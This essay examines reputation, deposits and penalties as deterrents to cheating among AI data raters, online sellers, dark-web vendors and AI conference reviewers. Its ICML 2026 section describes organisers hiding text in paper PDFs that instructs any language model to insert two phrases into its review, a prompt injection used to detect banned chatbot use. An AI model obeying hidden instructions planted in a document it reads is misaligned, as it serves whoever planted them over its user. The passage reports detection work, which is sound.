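Good standing on a platform can serve as a bond only if it leads to future work, and often it leads to little. Katya had been working for two days when her first Mercor project stopped, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. Workers at Outlier fear what they call the empty queue. Bird and Schepers interviewed more than 50 contractors at Outlier and its competitors for AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*. One said that an email had arrived at about one in the morning announcing available tasks, but the tasks were gone by the time the worker woke up.

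Sudden cancellations lower the price of corruption. The rater in the earlier example could count on ten more weeks at $400 above the next-best pay, or $4,000. If the project instead had a 50 percent chance of ending each week, the extra pay would average only $800, and with 5 percent detection the price of corruption would fall from $200 to $40. This can happen even if replacement accounts are expensive, because the platform's own cancellations reduce what a rater loses when it revokes access.

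Low pay further reduces what a worker loses when an account is revoked. AlgorithmWatch describes John, a British doctoral student who joined Outlier at $15 an hour. In three months he did 36 hours of paid work and 12 of unpaid training, which lowered his average pay to $11.25 an hour. Workers in Portugal and Germany estimated their hourly pay, including unpaid time, at about $4 and $7. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, the median wage was $15 an hour, and two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks. Only 30 percent said they were paid when no tasks were available. People with grievances may have been more likely to answer the survey, but even a satisfied worker earning $15 an hour may be able to find similar pay elsewhere.

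John still has his Outlier account but no longer uses it, and losing it would have almost no effect on him. An idle British account could be valuable to someone in Nairobi, and its owner could collect half the earnings without doing any work. John gave no sign of wanting to do that. Still, a platform that verifies far more people than it can keep busy ends up with many accounts whose owners have little reason to protect them.

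Insecure work can also mean that careful workers earn less. Some Outlier projects paid a lower rate once workers passed the time limit, and nothing after a further limit. An American teacher with a doctorate spent two hours revising a document, fixed one of the two faults the system had flagged, couldn't find the other, and faced losing the whole payment. Someone in that position has an obvious reason to ask a chatbot for help. Katya, afraid that her second project would vanish like the first, started on a Sunday evening and worked until she had to sleep. A tired rater who is trying to earn as much as possible before a project ends is unlikely to read the later answers closely.

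Workers who do everything right can still lose their pay. One Outlier worker in India compared pairs of answers for about five hours a day over three days and earned between $20 and $30. Outlier then suspended the account, saying in an email that the worker had broken its policy. The worker asked why, got no proper answer and was paid nothing. This is the worker's account, and Outlier didn't respond to AlgorithmWatch's specific questions about unpaid wages. But it illustrates the danger that Shapiro and Stiglitz saw in deposits and deferred pay, because the firm that judged the breach also kept the money. *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours, chaotic scheduling* (Bitter, 2026) reports similar complaints from better-paid contractors about opaque dismissals.

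The bond may be stronger than this suggests, for two reasons. First, a worker's standing can outlast a project, as Katya's did when Mercor offered her more work within days. If she had been banned from the whole platform, she would have lost that offer and any later ones. Second, many workers badly need the income. In the American survey, 86 percent worried about meeting their financial responsibilities and a quarter relied on public assistance. For them, even an unreliable $15 an hour may be hard to replace. But need also makes a bribe more tempting, especially because the next project is less certain than the bribe.

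None of these reports measures whether insecure workers cheat more. A platform could test this by guaranteeing three months of paid hours to a random half of its new raters, then having trusted staff re-judge a sample of work from both halves. Paying a rater $15 an hour for eight idle hours a week would cost $120, which is a lot for a company that now pays nothing for waiting. The rater would also stand to lose that extra $120 a week if removed from the platform for cheating.

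## Online sellers: what a good rating earns and what a false one costs

The value of a clean record is hard to estimate for a rater who may never get another project, but in online trade it can be measured by what buyers pay. If two sellers offer the same goods and only one has a long record of good ratings, the difference in what buyers pay them is what the better-rated seller would lose by spoiling that record.

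### One dealer under eight names

Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, measured what a good rating earns a seller. One of them, John Swanson, dealt in old postcards on the auction site eBay, where his account had a score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He opened seven new accounts and made up 200 pairs of similar lots, such as two bundles of Valentine cards. A random device decided which lot in each pair he sold from his established account and which from a new one. The two lots went on sale in different weeks at the same starting price, and he gave every buyer the same service.

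In the 198 usable pairs, the established account sold 63 percent of its lots and the new accounts sold 56 percent. Allowing for unsold lots, buyers were willing to pay 8.1 percent more under the established name, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 lot. The estimate is rough, with a 95 percent range from just below zero to about 19 percent. Some of the premium may have come from Swanson's past customers, who did 24 percent of the bidding under the established name and 11 percent under the new ones.

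A dealer who sells 50 such lots a week would earn about $60 a week, or some $3,000 a year, from a good reputation. It would make no sense to risk that to cheat one buyer out of $15. But a dealer who took payment for 300 lots, shipped none of them and disappeared would collect $4,500.

A second experiment tested the effect of complaints. The researchers bought lots from three of the new accounts and left one or two negative ratings on each, saying that the goods were not as described. Swanson then sold 35 more pairs. The accounts with complaints sold 14 lots and the clean ones 16, with no measurable difference in what buyers would pay. The sample is small, but buyers had reason to care about complaints. In older eBay data, 0.7 percent of sales by sellers with a short, spotless record went wrong, compared with 2.5 percent for sellers with one earlier complaint or neutral rating.

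Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers never saw the complaints. At the time, eBay showed only a seller's positive ratings minus negative ones, and buyers had to click through to find out more. In 2003 it began to display the percentage of positive ratings too. In early work, the economists Cabral and Hortaçsu found that negative ratings affected prices only after that change.

### After the first bad rating

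Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed individual eBay sellers over time. A seller's sales grew by about 5 percent a week before the first negative rating and shrank by about 8 percent a week after it. If those rates lasted ten weeks, a seller who started at 100 sales a week would reach 163 without the negative rating and fall to 43 with it.

Later negative ratings did much less damage than the first and arrived about 25 percent faster. This fits the theory that people take less care of their reputation once it has lost value, although a seller who was already losing interest might show the same pattern. Sellers with worse records were more likely to leave eBay. Just before leaving, sellers received more negative ratings than their lifetime average, so some of them probably stopped trying or began to cheat once they had decided to go. A rater in the last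 week of a project is also about to leave, and so has less reason to protect a good record.

### Buying five stars

Sellers can also pay for good ratings. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021), research assistants went into Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. Over nine months they identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were asking for fake reviews, and the researchers tracked those products on Amazon. On an average day in 2020, the researchers found about 23 such groups, with some 16,000 members each. Facebook occasionally deleted groups, but new ones soon replaced them.

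Sellers posted photos of products such as toilet-paper holders. A group member would search for the product on Amazon, buy it, wait about ten days and leave a five-star review. The seller then refunded the price through PayPal and, for about 15 percent of products, added a commission, which averaged $6.24.

Suppose the product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make. The seller gets most of the refund back as Amazon's payment for the sale, but loses about $4.40 to sales tax, Amazon's 8 percent commission and PayPal's fee. Adding the $15 cost of the product brings the seller's cost for the review to about $19. A genuine sale earns the seller $8, so the review pays for itself if it brings in 2.4 extra sales. If the product cost $20 to make, the review would need to bring in about eight. Other things being equal, fake reviews therefore pay best for goods that are cheap to make.

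Once recruiting began, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled and their average rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5. Estimated sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week. Many sellers cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the reviews.

Amazon made a cleaner comparison possible in mid-March 2020, when it deleted reviews at far above its usual rate. Sellers of 74 products happened to start recruiting fake reviewers around then, and the products' review counts barely rose. This let He and colleagues compare them with similar products whose sellers recruited at other times. Amazon ranks products by sales, with 1 as the best seller. The rank number of the 74 products rose by about 22 percent, meaning that they sold worse relative to others, while the rank number of the products that got their fake reviews fell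 by about 16 percent.

Outside the purge, Amazon deleted reviews too late to matter much. It removed about 43 percent of the reviews on products whose sellers had recruited reviewers, and 23 percent of those on other products. Deleted reviews had been up for more than 100 days on average, and half had lasted at least 53 days. Half of the recruiting campaigns, by contrast, were over within about a week. The products kept their better position in search results for at least two months, and the researchers saw no sign that Amazon banned the sellers. Amazon seems to have been fairly good at finding fake reviews, but a seller who was caught lost little more than the review.

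The delay harmed customers. After sellers stopped recruiting fake reviewers, average ratings fell below their starting level. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when recruiting began, more than a fifth of new ratings were one-star two months after it ended. These results suggest that most buyers of fake reviews were selling poor goods, rather than good new products that just needed to get noticed.

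Amazon's "Verified Purchase" label, which confirms that a reviewer bought the item, works as a credential. It made each fake review more expensive, because someone had to buy the product, and it kept out the cheapest bots. But 98 percent of the deleted reviews carried the label, compared with 96 percent of those that stayed up. Sellers also recruited only people with an American account and a history of reviews, so a good record made a reviewer more likely to be offered a bribe.

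### Fines for fake reviews

Governments have since added penalties that platforms can't impose. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule in effect since October 2024 bans fake reviews and payment for reviews on the condition that they are positive. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at more than $53,000 per violation. If a fake review earns a seller $20 in profit, a fine of that size makes it unprofitable on average when the chance of being fined exceeds about one in 2,650.

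The real chance is probably much lower. In 2020, the Facebook groups carried about 13,000 requests a day in total, although many sellers posted the same request in several groups. By December 2025, the FTC had sent ten warning letters under the new rule and alleged a violation in one case, according to DLA Piper (2025). In April 2026, it announced a proposed settlement with the makers of TruHeight, a children's growth supplement, whom it accused of rewarding customers for five-star reviews and having employees write fake ones. A complaint against Premium Home Service, a home-repair company, followed in May. Many sellers are also hard to reach. Of those He and colleagues could find in American trademark records, 84 percent were in China.

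The FTC also banned Rytr, an AI writing service, from generating customer reviews in 2024. Mondaq reports that it later set that order aside after concluding that the complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

In Britain, a 2024 law lets the Competition and Markets Authority fine companies directly. Between April and October 2026, the authority imposed fines of over £11.8 million across all its consumer cases. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) lists five investigations into misleading reviews, including investigations of the food-delivery company Just Eat and the car-sales site Autotrader. All five were still open in October.

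None of these actions came with a count of fake reviews before and after, so the number they prevented is unknown. The trade continues. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026) describes black markets for Amazon and Google reviews that still operate openly, often on Facebook. Authorities in Singapore allege that one man supplied about 100 businesses with reviews, some written by AI and others by paid reviewers recruited on the messaging app Telegram, according to AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026).

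Google said it blocked or removed more than 240 million reviews in 2024, up from 170 million the year before, which could mean better detection, more cheating or both. The rewards for cheating may also be growing, because shoppers increasingly ask AI systems what to buy. According to research by the review site Trustpilot, reported in Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026), this shift makes customer reviews matter well beyond the sites that host them.

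### Drug markets that held deposits

Ordinary shopping sites seldom ask sellers for a deposit against fraud, but illegal drug markets on the dark web, the part of the internet that hides its users' locations, often do. Their sellers are anonymous and buyers can't sue, so the markets combine several safeguards. A new seller typically pays a bond, often a few hundred dollars, which the operator can keep if the seller cheats. Some markets waive the bond for sellers with a good record elsewhere, and some never return it, which makes it an entry fee. The operator also holds the payment for each order in escrow until the buyer confirms delivery, and buyers then rate the seller.

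Most deals on online drug markets seem to go as promised. *Traveling the Silk Road* (Christin, 2013) examined the first large market of this kind and found that about 98 percent of ratings were four or five stars out of five. *The Economic Functioning of Online Drugs Markets* (Bhaskar, Linacre and Machin, 2019) analysed more than 1.5 million sales on several markets and found that few received bad ratings. Vendors with bad ratings lost sales and were more likely to leave. Ratings can be inflated here too, and buyers can more easily tell whether a package arrived than what is in it.

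The markets used bonds, escrow and ratings together, so their good results don't show that the bonds worked. A $500 bond would deter someone planning to open an account, cheat a few buyers out of $50 each and start again, but it would hardly affect an established vendor. In April 2012 a highly rated Silk Road vendor called Tony76 held a sale, persuaded buyers to release their money before delivery, and vanished. A vendor with $20,000 of such orders would gain forty times the bond. Only the future income from the vendor's reputation could outweigh that gain, and losing that income wouldn't deter a vendor who already plans to quit.

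The operators could steal far more. In March 2015 the people who ran Evolution, then the leading market, shut it down and took about $12 million of their users' money. American prosecutors say the operators of Wall Street Market took about $11 million in the same way in 2019. An operator who takes a 4 percent commission on $300,000 of daily sales earns $12,000 a day, so it would take almost three years to earn as much as the operator could steal from $12 million in escrow. The risk of arrest makes theft more attractive, because the operator may not stay in business that long.

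Some markets offered a technical remedy in which the buyer, the vendor and the operator each held a key to the payment. Any two of the three could release it, so an operator acting alone couldn't take the money. This was harder to use than ordinary escrow, and many users kept trusting the operator.

When a market closed, the deposits were lost, but vendors could keep their reputations. A vendor can publish a cryptographic key and later use the matching secret key to prove on a new site that the same person is behind the name. Bhaskar and his co-authors found no evidence that the closures of Silk Road and its successor, or the theft by Evolution's operators, deterred people from the trade, as new markets quickly took over.

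A 2017 police operation did more damage to reputations. Dutch police secretly ran a market called Hansa for about a month before closing it. Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018) found in *Lost in the Dream?* that vendors who moved on from Hansa were more likely to start over under new names. An old name was no longer worth keeping if the police might know who was behind it.

### From parcels to labels

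A buyer who pays for 36 postcards and receives 20 will notice at once and know whom to blame. But a developer who pays for 1,000 preference labels and receives them all can't tell from the delivery that ten are false. Economists call something a credence good if customers can't judge its quality even after receiving it. Car repair is one example, because most drivers can't tell whether the old part needed replacing.

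Sellers of credence goods, whose quality customers can't judge even after buying, earn their reputations on whatever customers can see. Developers can see a rater's speed, tidy explanations and agreement with colleagues, all of which a patient saboteur can supply. Letting developers rate their raters would therefore not reproduce the eBay result, and might just inflate scores as it did on Mechanical Turk. The developer would first need trusted staff to re-judge a sample of the raters' work, because it doesn't otherwise find out whether the work was good, as an eBay buyer does when the item arrives.

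The timing of that check matters as much as its accuracy. Amazon usually deleted fake reviews after sellers had already benefited from them, but its deletions in March 2020 came early enough to wipe out the gain. A developer who re-judges a sample before training can still discard a bad rater's labels, while one who does it two months later has to retrain the model or keep it as it is. Holding back part of the pay until the check is finished would work like escrow, and it would take less from the rater than a deposit paid in advance.

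Amazon's reviewers are more like raters than its sellers are, because a product review is a form of human feedback. Reviewers who were bribed usually received a free product, and those with a long history were more useful to the briber. If a platform checks its most trusted raters least, a briber has the same reason to approach them first.

If a platform took deposits, someone would have to hold the money. A $50 deposit from each of Outlier's 900,000 freelancers would total $45 million. A registered company can't easily disappear with the money, as Evolution's operators did, but it would still have the motive for false accusations that Shapiro and Stiglitz described. An independent custodian, or a payment that needs two of three keys, would at least keep the money out of the company's sole control.

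A developer can check a red-teamer's report by running the prompt, much as a buyer can check a parcel by opening it. This lets honest testers build a meaningful track record. But it doesn't reveal a fault that a tester found and kept back to sell, because the developer never knew to expect a report of it.

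## Peer review at AI conferences: false reviewers and forfeited papers

Most reviewers at an AI conference have submitted papers of their own, which the organisers can refuse to publish, so the conference doesn't need to ask for a separate deposit. Since 2025, several large conferences have refused to publish papers by reviewers who neglected their duties or broke the rules. Peer review resembles preference rating in that a reviewer reads something, scores it and gives reasons, and honest reviewers often disagree.

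### Finding reviewers for 24,661 papers

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 6,538 papers in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026. It accepted about 27 percent of the 2026 papers. In computer science, a paper at a leading conference can count for as much as a journal article, so these decisions affect careers and funding. ICML needed 17,886 reviewers in 2026. Above them were 1,728 area chairs, who each supervise the reviewing of a group of papers. Above the area chairs were 251 senior area chairs and a handful of program chairs who run the whole process.

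The program chairs can't know that many reviewers personally. According to *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025), researchers sign up to review through an online form or create a profile on a reviewing platform, giving their employer, past publications and an email address. The chairs check that the publication record is good enough, then write to the address supplied.

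Software then matches reviewers to papers by comparing the text of each paper with the reviewers' past work and taking account of bids, in which reviewers say which papers they would like to review. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (Jecmen, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses a formula, adapted from one used at a large conference in 2016, in which a bid doubles the reviewer's score for that paper. A reviewer with a 0.9 match who doesn't bid scores 0.45, which is lower than the 0.5 scored by a reviewer with a 0.5 match who does. The software then looks for the set of assignments with the highest total score, subject to limits such as three reviewers per paper and no reviewer with a declared conflict of interest.

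As submissions grew, conferences began to require authors to review. The Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR) had about 9,000 reviewers and more than 30,000 authors in 2024, and called it unfair that so many people benefited from reviewing without doing any. From 2025 it required authors to review, with some exceptions. According to *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, each ICML paper must have one qualified author nominated as its "reciprocal reviewer", and anyone with four or more papers must review or help organise the conference. ACL Rolling Review's *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* (2025) explains why a shared reviewing service for language-processing conferences dropped a similar rule. Some big labs had nominated the same senior author for all their papers, and so received far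 more reviewing than they contributed. The service now requires every qualified author to be available to review.

### Ninety-four false reviewers

A publication record is the main credential for reviewing, and it is public, so anyone can claim somebody else's. OpenReview, a nonprofit platform used by more than 2,000 conferences and workshops, investigated several AI conferences in early 2024 and again in April 2025. Its staff found 94 reviewer profiles with false identities, some of them for senior roles.

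Shah and colleagues describe how a dishonest researcher picks a real academic with a suitable record and signs up under that name, with an email address the researcher controls. The chairs look at the record, which is genuine, and accept the reviewer. The researcher then uses the false account to bid on their own paper, or adjusts the false profile or the paper's wording so that the software rates the two as a close match. If the false reviewer is assigned the paper, the researcher writes a favourable review of their own work. Some researchers created several false reviewers to improve their chances, and others traded favourable reviews with a partner.

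OpenReview had verified the email address on all 94 profiles by sending a link for the owner to click. Ninety-two addresses belonged to reputable universities, and the other two used the web domains of defunct institutions. Many universities let members and visitors create extra addresses, called aliases. In many cases, someone with access to a university account had created an alias that looked like the name of a real academic there. The check therefore confirmed that someone controlled the address, but not that it was the person named on the profile.

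Ninety-four is a minimum, since it counts only the profiles that investigators found, and we cannot tell from it how common the fraud is. Shah and colleagues, who all work for OpenReview or sit on its board, know of no similar investigation at other platforms. Many conferences import their reviewer lists from previous years, so an impostor who gets in once may receive invitations indefinitely.

Losing a false profile is a minor loss for a researcher, who can create another in minutes. The greater risk is that investigators will trace the profile to the researcher, who may then face a publishing ban or a report to their employer. A false reviewer leaves a clue, because the scheme only works if the profile reviews particular papers.

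### Tying a record to its owner

Shah and colleagues recommend checking that reviewers really wrote the papers on their profiles. A platform can require reviewers to use the same account or email address that submitted those papers. It can also have them log in through ORCID, a service that gives researchers a permanent number, and compare that number with the one on their publications. ORCID doesn't verify anyone's identity or stop people from registering twice, but an impostor would still need access to an account the real academic had used to publish. This would make it much harder to create false reviewers without requiring anyone to collect passports, though an academic could still lend an account to a friend.

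It also doesn't help with reviewers who have never published through the platform. For them, Shah and colleagues suggest vouching, where an established researcher confirms that a newcomer is genuine. The preprint site arXiv already asks for this from new authors at institutions it hasn't verified. Under the proposal, consequences would spread through the network, so a researcher who vouched for an impostor would face them too.

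Someone who vouches for another person then stakes their own reputation on that person's conduct. This is reasonably fair, because they choose whom to support and can refuse. But the penalty is hard to set. If a professor could lose the right to review over one bad student, few professors would vouch for anyone they hadn't worked with for years, and capable researchers without connections would be shut out. If the penalty were mild, people would vouch as a favour. Dishonest researchers could also vouch for each other, so investigators who found one impostor would need to examine everyone connected to that person.

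Other recommendations take less effort. Platforms can look closely at profiles created shortly before a deadline, search for duplicates, and compare IP addresses or browser details. Universities can watch for aliases that resemble another person's name. OpenReview has adopted several of the proposals.

### Rings of real reviewers

Reviewers can also cheat under their own names, which identity checks don't prevent. In a collusion ring, several authors bid to review one another's papers, hide their connections and give each other good reviews.

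Jecmen and colleagues tested whether a conference could detect such rings from the bids. They added artificial rings to two datasets, one based on real bids from 596 reviewers at a 2021 conference and the other partly synthetic, with 2,483 reviewers. They then ran several fraud-detection algorithms, including two that had worked well in other settings. When ten colluders bid on all of each other's papers, no algorithm produced a list that overlapped with the true ring by more than 31 percent. A list of ten names with five correct would score 33 percent by this measure, because five of the 15 people in the list or the ring would be in both. Punishing everyone on such a list would hit about as many innocent people as guilty ones.

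Colluders who escaped detection reviewed up to 30 percent of the papers by other members of their ring in one dataset and up to 24 percent in the other. Up to 54 and 35 percent of these colluders, respectively, had at least one of their own papers reviewed by another member. Nobody knows how closely this resembles real rings, whose methods are secret. The detection algorithms used only bids and authorship. A conference could also use reviewers' expertise, which might expose someone who bids on a friend's paper in an unfamiliar field.

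Organisers can instead make collusion less useful without finding out who is colluding. Some conferences have added chance to the assignment and capped the probability that any reviewer gets any particular paper. With a cap of 50 percent, a colluder has at most an even chance of being assigned a friend's paper. The cap also applies to honest specialists, so some papers go to less suitable reviewers. A large AI conference in 2021 prevented pairs of reviewers from reviewing each other's papers, but a ring of three can get round that rule if each member reviews the next one's paper.

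The organisers of NeurIPS, one of the two largest machine-learning conferences, relied less on bids when assigning papers to reviewers in 2025 because they were concerned about collusion rings and fake accounts. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) acknowledges that this probably made the reviews noisier in other ways and gave the chairs more work. The change also made assignments depend more on text matching, which a dishonest author can manipulate too.

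Journals have had similar trouble on a larger scale after letting outsiders choose reviewers. Hindawi, an open-access publisher that Wiley bought in 2021, published many special issues run by guest editors, who could select reviewers and decide which papers to accept. Some abused that authority to publish papers from paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of fake or worthless articles. Hindawi announced 511 retractions in September 2022 and retracted more than 8,000 articles in 2023. Wiley paused the special issues and later dropped the Hindawi name. A publisher can dismiss a guest editor, but dismissal is a weak threat to someone who wanted the position for only one issue.

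### A paper as a bond

At CVPR in 2025, area chairs could flag a review as "highly irresponsible". Examples included one-sentence reviews, reviews written by AI and reviews that missed a substantial part of the paper. CVPR told the chairs to use the flag sparingly, and not for misunderstandings or differences of opinion. The program chairs then decided whether to desk-reject the reviewer's own papers, regardless of the papers' merits. They rejected 19 papers that would otherwise have been accepted.

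The value of this bond depends on the quality of the reviewer's own paper, since a poor one would probably have been rejected anyway. Rejection is also temporary, because authors can usually submit the same work to another conference a few months later. The language-processing conferences partly address this by also barring offenders from the next round of submissions.

One of those conferences, EMNLP, recruited 13,048 reviewers in 2025 and judged 69 of them highly irresponsible. It applied that label to reviewers who had at least three assigned papers, submitted none of the reviews despite repeated reminders, and gave no notice of a delay or emergency. EMNLP said that its program chairs, the editors of the reviewing service and an ethics committee had discussed the penalties for two months. According to the chairs' letter, as quoted in a post on the forum CSPaper, 82 of the 8,174 submissions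 were rejected as a penalty. NeurIPS reported 11 cases that year.

*Responsible Reviewing Initiative for NeurIPS 2025*, by Koniusz, Chen and colleagues, describes a milder penalty that NeurIPS also tried. Authors who still owed reviews could not see the reviews of their own papers until they finished, and neither could their co-authors. At worst, they lost the first five days of the limited time for reading reviews and replying. Software can detect lateness every time, so this small penalty was almost certain. A reviewer could escape it by submitting a worthless review, so the conference kept desk rejection in reserve for those cases.

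The people who decide on these penalties have less reason to abuse them than a platform that keeps a dismissed worker's wages. A conference earns nothing by rejecting a paper, and CVPR doesn't allow its 2026 program chairs to submit papers to that year's conference. CVPR's 2025 chairs planned to share reviewers' records, including lateness, privately with the organisers of related conferences. That would make it harder for a bad reviewer to start again elsewhere, but it would also pass on the record of a good reviewer who had been wrongly judged.

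### The hidden phrases at ICML 2026

The largest use of the penalty so far was against reviewers who broke a ban on large language models. ICML offered reviewers two policies in 2026. The conservative policy banned large language models at every stage. The permissive policy let reviewers use one to understand a paper or polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or write the review. Reviewers stated a preference, and the organisers assigned the conservative policy only to people who had chosen it or had said that either was fine. Everyone who was later punished had therefore agreed to the ban, according to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues.

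To catch violations, the organisers hid text in each paper's PDF that software could read but a person normally wouldn't see. The text instructed any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of about 170,000, so any given pair had a less than one in ten billion chance of being picked. A reviewer who uploaded the PDF to a chatbot, asked for a review and pasted in the result would unknowingly submit both phrases. In tests before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80 percent of the time. A person checked every review containing the phrases, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was commenting on it.

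The method flagged 795 reviews, about 1.5 percent of the roughly 53,000 written under the conservative policy. The organisers deleted the flagged reviews, which came from 506 reviewers. They also removed 51 of these reviewers from the pool and deleted all their reviews, because more than half of them had been flagged. They rejected 497 papers, about 2 percent of all submissions, belonging to 398 of the flagged reviewers.

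The other 108, or 21 percent of those caught, lost no paper because they were not the reciprocal reviewer for any paper still under consideration. Some may have co-authored a paper that had someone else as its reciprocal reviewer, but the penalty didn't extend to those papers. These 108 people therefore had no bond to forfeit, and the conference could only delete their reviews or remove them as reviewers.

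The organisers estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one of the 53,000 reviews at one in 10,000. In the earlier formula for the price of corruption, (p − f)(B + V), the rate of false convictions f was therefore almost zero, unlike in the case of the contractors dismissed for AI use on their colleagues' word. An innocent reviewer had practically no reason to fear the test, which made a large penalty easier to defend.

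### How much the test missed

Detection was much weaker. Agarwal and colleagues warned that the method might catch only the most careless uses, such as pasting in a chatbot's review without reading it closely. A reviewer could evade detection by removing the hidden text or rewriting the chatbot's answer, and the trick was publicly known for almost the whole reviewing period.

In July 2026, after the review process had ended, Kim, Deng and colleagues anonymously surveyed reviewers whom the organisers had not caught. Of those who had been under the ban, 22.5 percent admitted using a language model. Reviewers at the conference averaged about five reviews each, so about 10,000 people wrote the 53,000 reviews. If the survey is representative, about 2,150 of them broke the rule without being caught. The organisers caught 506, which would be about one offender in five.

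Another measure suggests the hidden phrases caught a smaller share of the reviews. The researchers ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, software designed to recognise AI-written text. It classified only 52 percent of reviews of papers under the conservative policy as written by a human, and the rest as partly or wholly AI-generated. If those classifications were correct, the hidden phrases exposed about 3 percent of the reviews that involved AI. This figure may be too low, because Pangram makes mistakes and the rules allowed ordinary spelling and grammar checkers.

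These estimates show roughly how much a reviewer risked by breaking the rule. If a typical paper had a 27 percent chance of acceptance, a reviewer with one such paper and a 20 percent chance of being caught would lower the paper's chance of acceptance by about 5 percentage points. With a 3 percent chance of being caught, the drop would be less than 1 point, but using a chatbot could save days of work. The embarrassment of explaining the rejection to co-authors may have deterred reviewers more than the loss of the paper.

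The ban did change behaviour. The organisers randomly assigned some of the reviewers who would accept either policy to one of the two. Pangram classified 48 percent of the reviews from those under the ban as human-written, compared with 35 percent from those under the permissive policy. Both groups risked penalties for breaking their assigned rules, so the experiment shows the effect of a stricter rule, but not how much of that effect came from the threat to reject papers.

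It is also unclear how much harm the violations did. In a separate part of the experiment, the organisers took the papers whose authors had allowed the permissive policy and moved a random tenth of them to the conservative one. They accepted 27.0 percent of the moved papers and 26.5 percent of the others, and the average scores were nearly identical. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7 percent longer, and area chairs rated them very slightly higher. Area chairs may be impressed by length, and many reviewers ignored their assigned policy, so a real difference in quality could have gone unnoticed. Agarwal and colleagues punished reviewers for provably breaking a promise, and said explicitly that they were not judging the quality of the flagged reviews.

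### Co-authors who lose too

A paper usually has several authors, and a desk rejection punishes all of them. If each of the 497 papers at ICML had five authors, one of whom broke the rule, nearly 2,000 authorships belonged to people who hadn't. EMNLP's chairs regretted the effect on co-authors who had met their own obligations. Some of those co-authors asked to remove the offender's name so that the paper could go ahead. The chairs refused, because leaving out someone who had done the research would break the rules on authorship.

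Defenders reply that submitting a paper creates a shared duty. ACL Rolling Review argues that people who agree to be co-authors also accept the work that comes with it, including reviewing. Collective punishment gives colleagues a reason to remind each other to review, which they can do more easily than a program chair can. ICML goes further. For offenses such as collusion or submitting large amounts of low-quality AI-generated work, it may reject every paper that shares an author with the offending one. Agarwal and colleagues told heads of research groups that their papers could be at risk even if they knew nothing of the abuse.

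This argument works better for some breaches than for others, because the threat of punishment can't make co-authors prevent what they can't observe. A co-author can ask whether a colleague has submitted the promised reviews, and the colleague can easily show that they have. But a co-author can't tell whether the colleague secretly used a chatbot to write them, and may not be allowed to see the confidential reviews.

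### What a rejected paper can't punish

A penalty this severe requires strong evidence, and most bad reviewing doesn't leave any. Zhong (2026), in *Want Better ML Reviews?*, points out that CVPR mostly used desk rejection against people who had abandoned their reviews. A reviewer who writes "needs more experiments" about every paper, or who misunderstands a basic fact and refuses to reconsider, is rarely punished. Zhong compares desk rejection to a felony charge in a system with no lesser offences.

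Bad judgement is hard to prove partly because honest reviewers disagree so much. Kim, Lee and Lee (2025), in *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards*, discuss two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate groups of reviewers judge the same papers. Between 16 and 23 percent of the papers could have been accepted or rejected depending on the group. Careful reading is also hard to test. Kim, Deng and colleagues describe another experiment, in which researchers put a deliberate flaw in a paper at a major conference, much like a gold question. Only one of 79 human reviews noticed it, so a chair who punished everyone who missed the flaw would have had to punish nearly all the reviewers.

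Authors who serve as reviewers also have a conflict of interest, because their own papers compete with the ones they judge. A harsh review may slightly improve their own chances. Jecmen and colleagues mention an experiment in which people in a competitive setting marked down their rivals. The threat of desk rejection gives such reviewers a reason to make their reviews look thorough, but not to make them fair.

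Requiring all authors to review may also reduce effort. Zhong calls this a "slow-acting poison", because a reluctant reviewer will do just enough to protect their own paper. Some co-authors contributed only a specialised part of the work and can't judge papers on other subjects. One conference told reviewers to "do your best" with papers outside their field. In 2025, NeurIPS noticed reviewers raising their scores to end an argument with the authors, then staying silent or critical in private discussion with the area chair.

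Organisers respond that they don't have enough volunteers. ACL Rolling Review expected that drawing on all qualified authors would reduce the average load to about four papers each. It allows exemptions for reasons such as parental leave, and later added lack of the right expertise as grounds for requesting one. CVPR let authors opt out without giving a reason, according to *CVPR 2025 Insights #1*, Ramos's account of the conference's opening session. Easy exemptions keep out the least willing reviewers, but they weaken the rule that everyone who submits a paper should help.

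### Points instead of papers

Zhong proposes a currency called OpenReview Points, which researchers would earn by reviewing and spend at any participating conference. In Zhong's example, an ordinary review earns 1 point, an emergency review 2, and recognition as an outstanding reviewer another 3. In the same example, researchers could spend 5 points to skip a reviewing duty, 50 to get an extra expert opinion on a disputed paper, or 100 for free conference registration.

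Authors would also deposit about 10 points with each paper. They would get the points back if the paper was accepted or was at least a fair attempt, and lose them if it was clearly unready. Replacing a lost deposit would take ten more reviews. A deposit of points avoids the usual problem with entry fees, which hardly affect the rich and shut out the poor, but it favours researchers with more free time. Zhong accepts that people with strong institutional support would find it easier to earn points, and regards their extra reviewing as a benefit to everyone.

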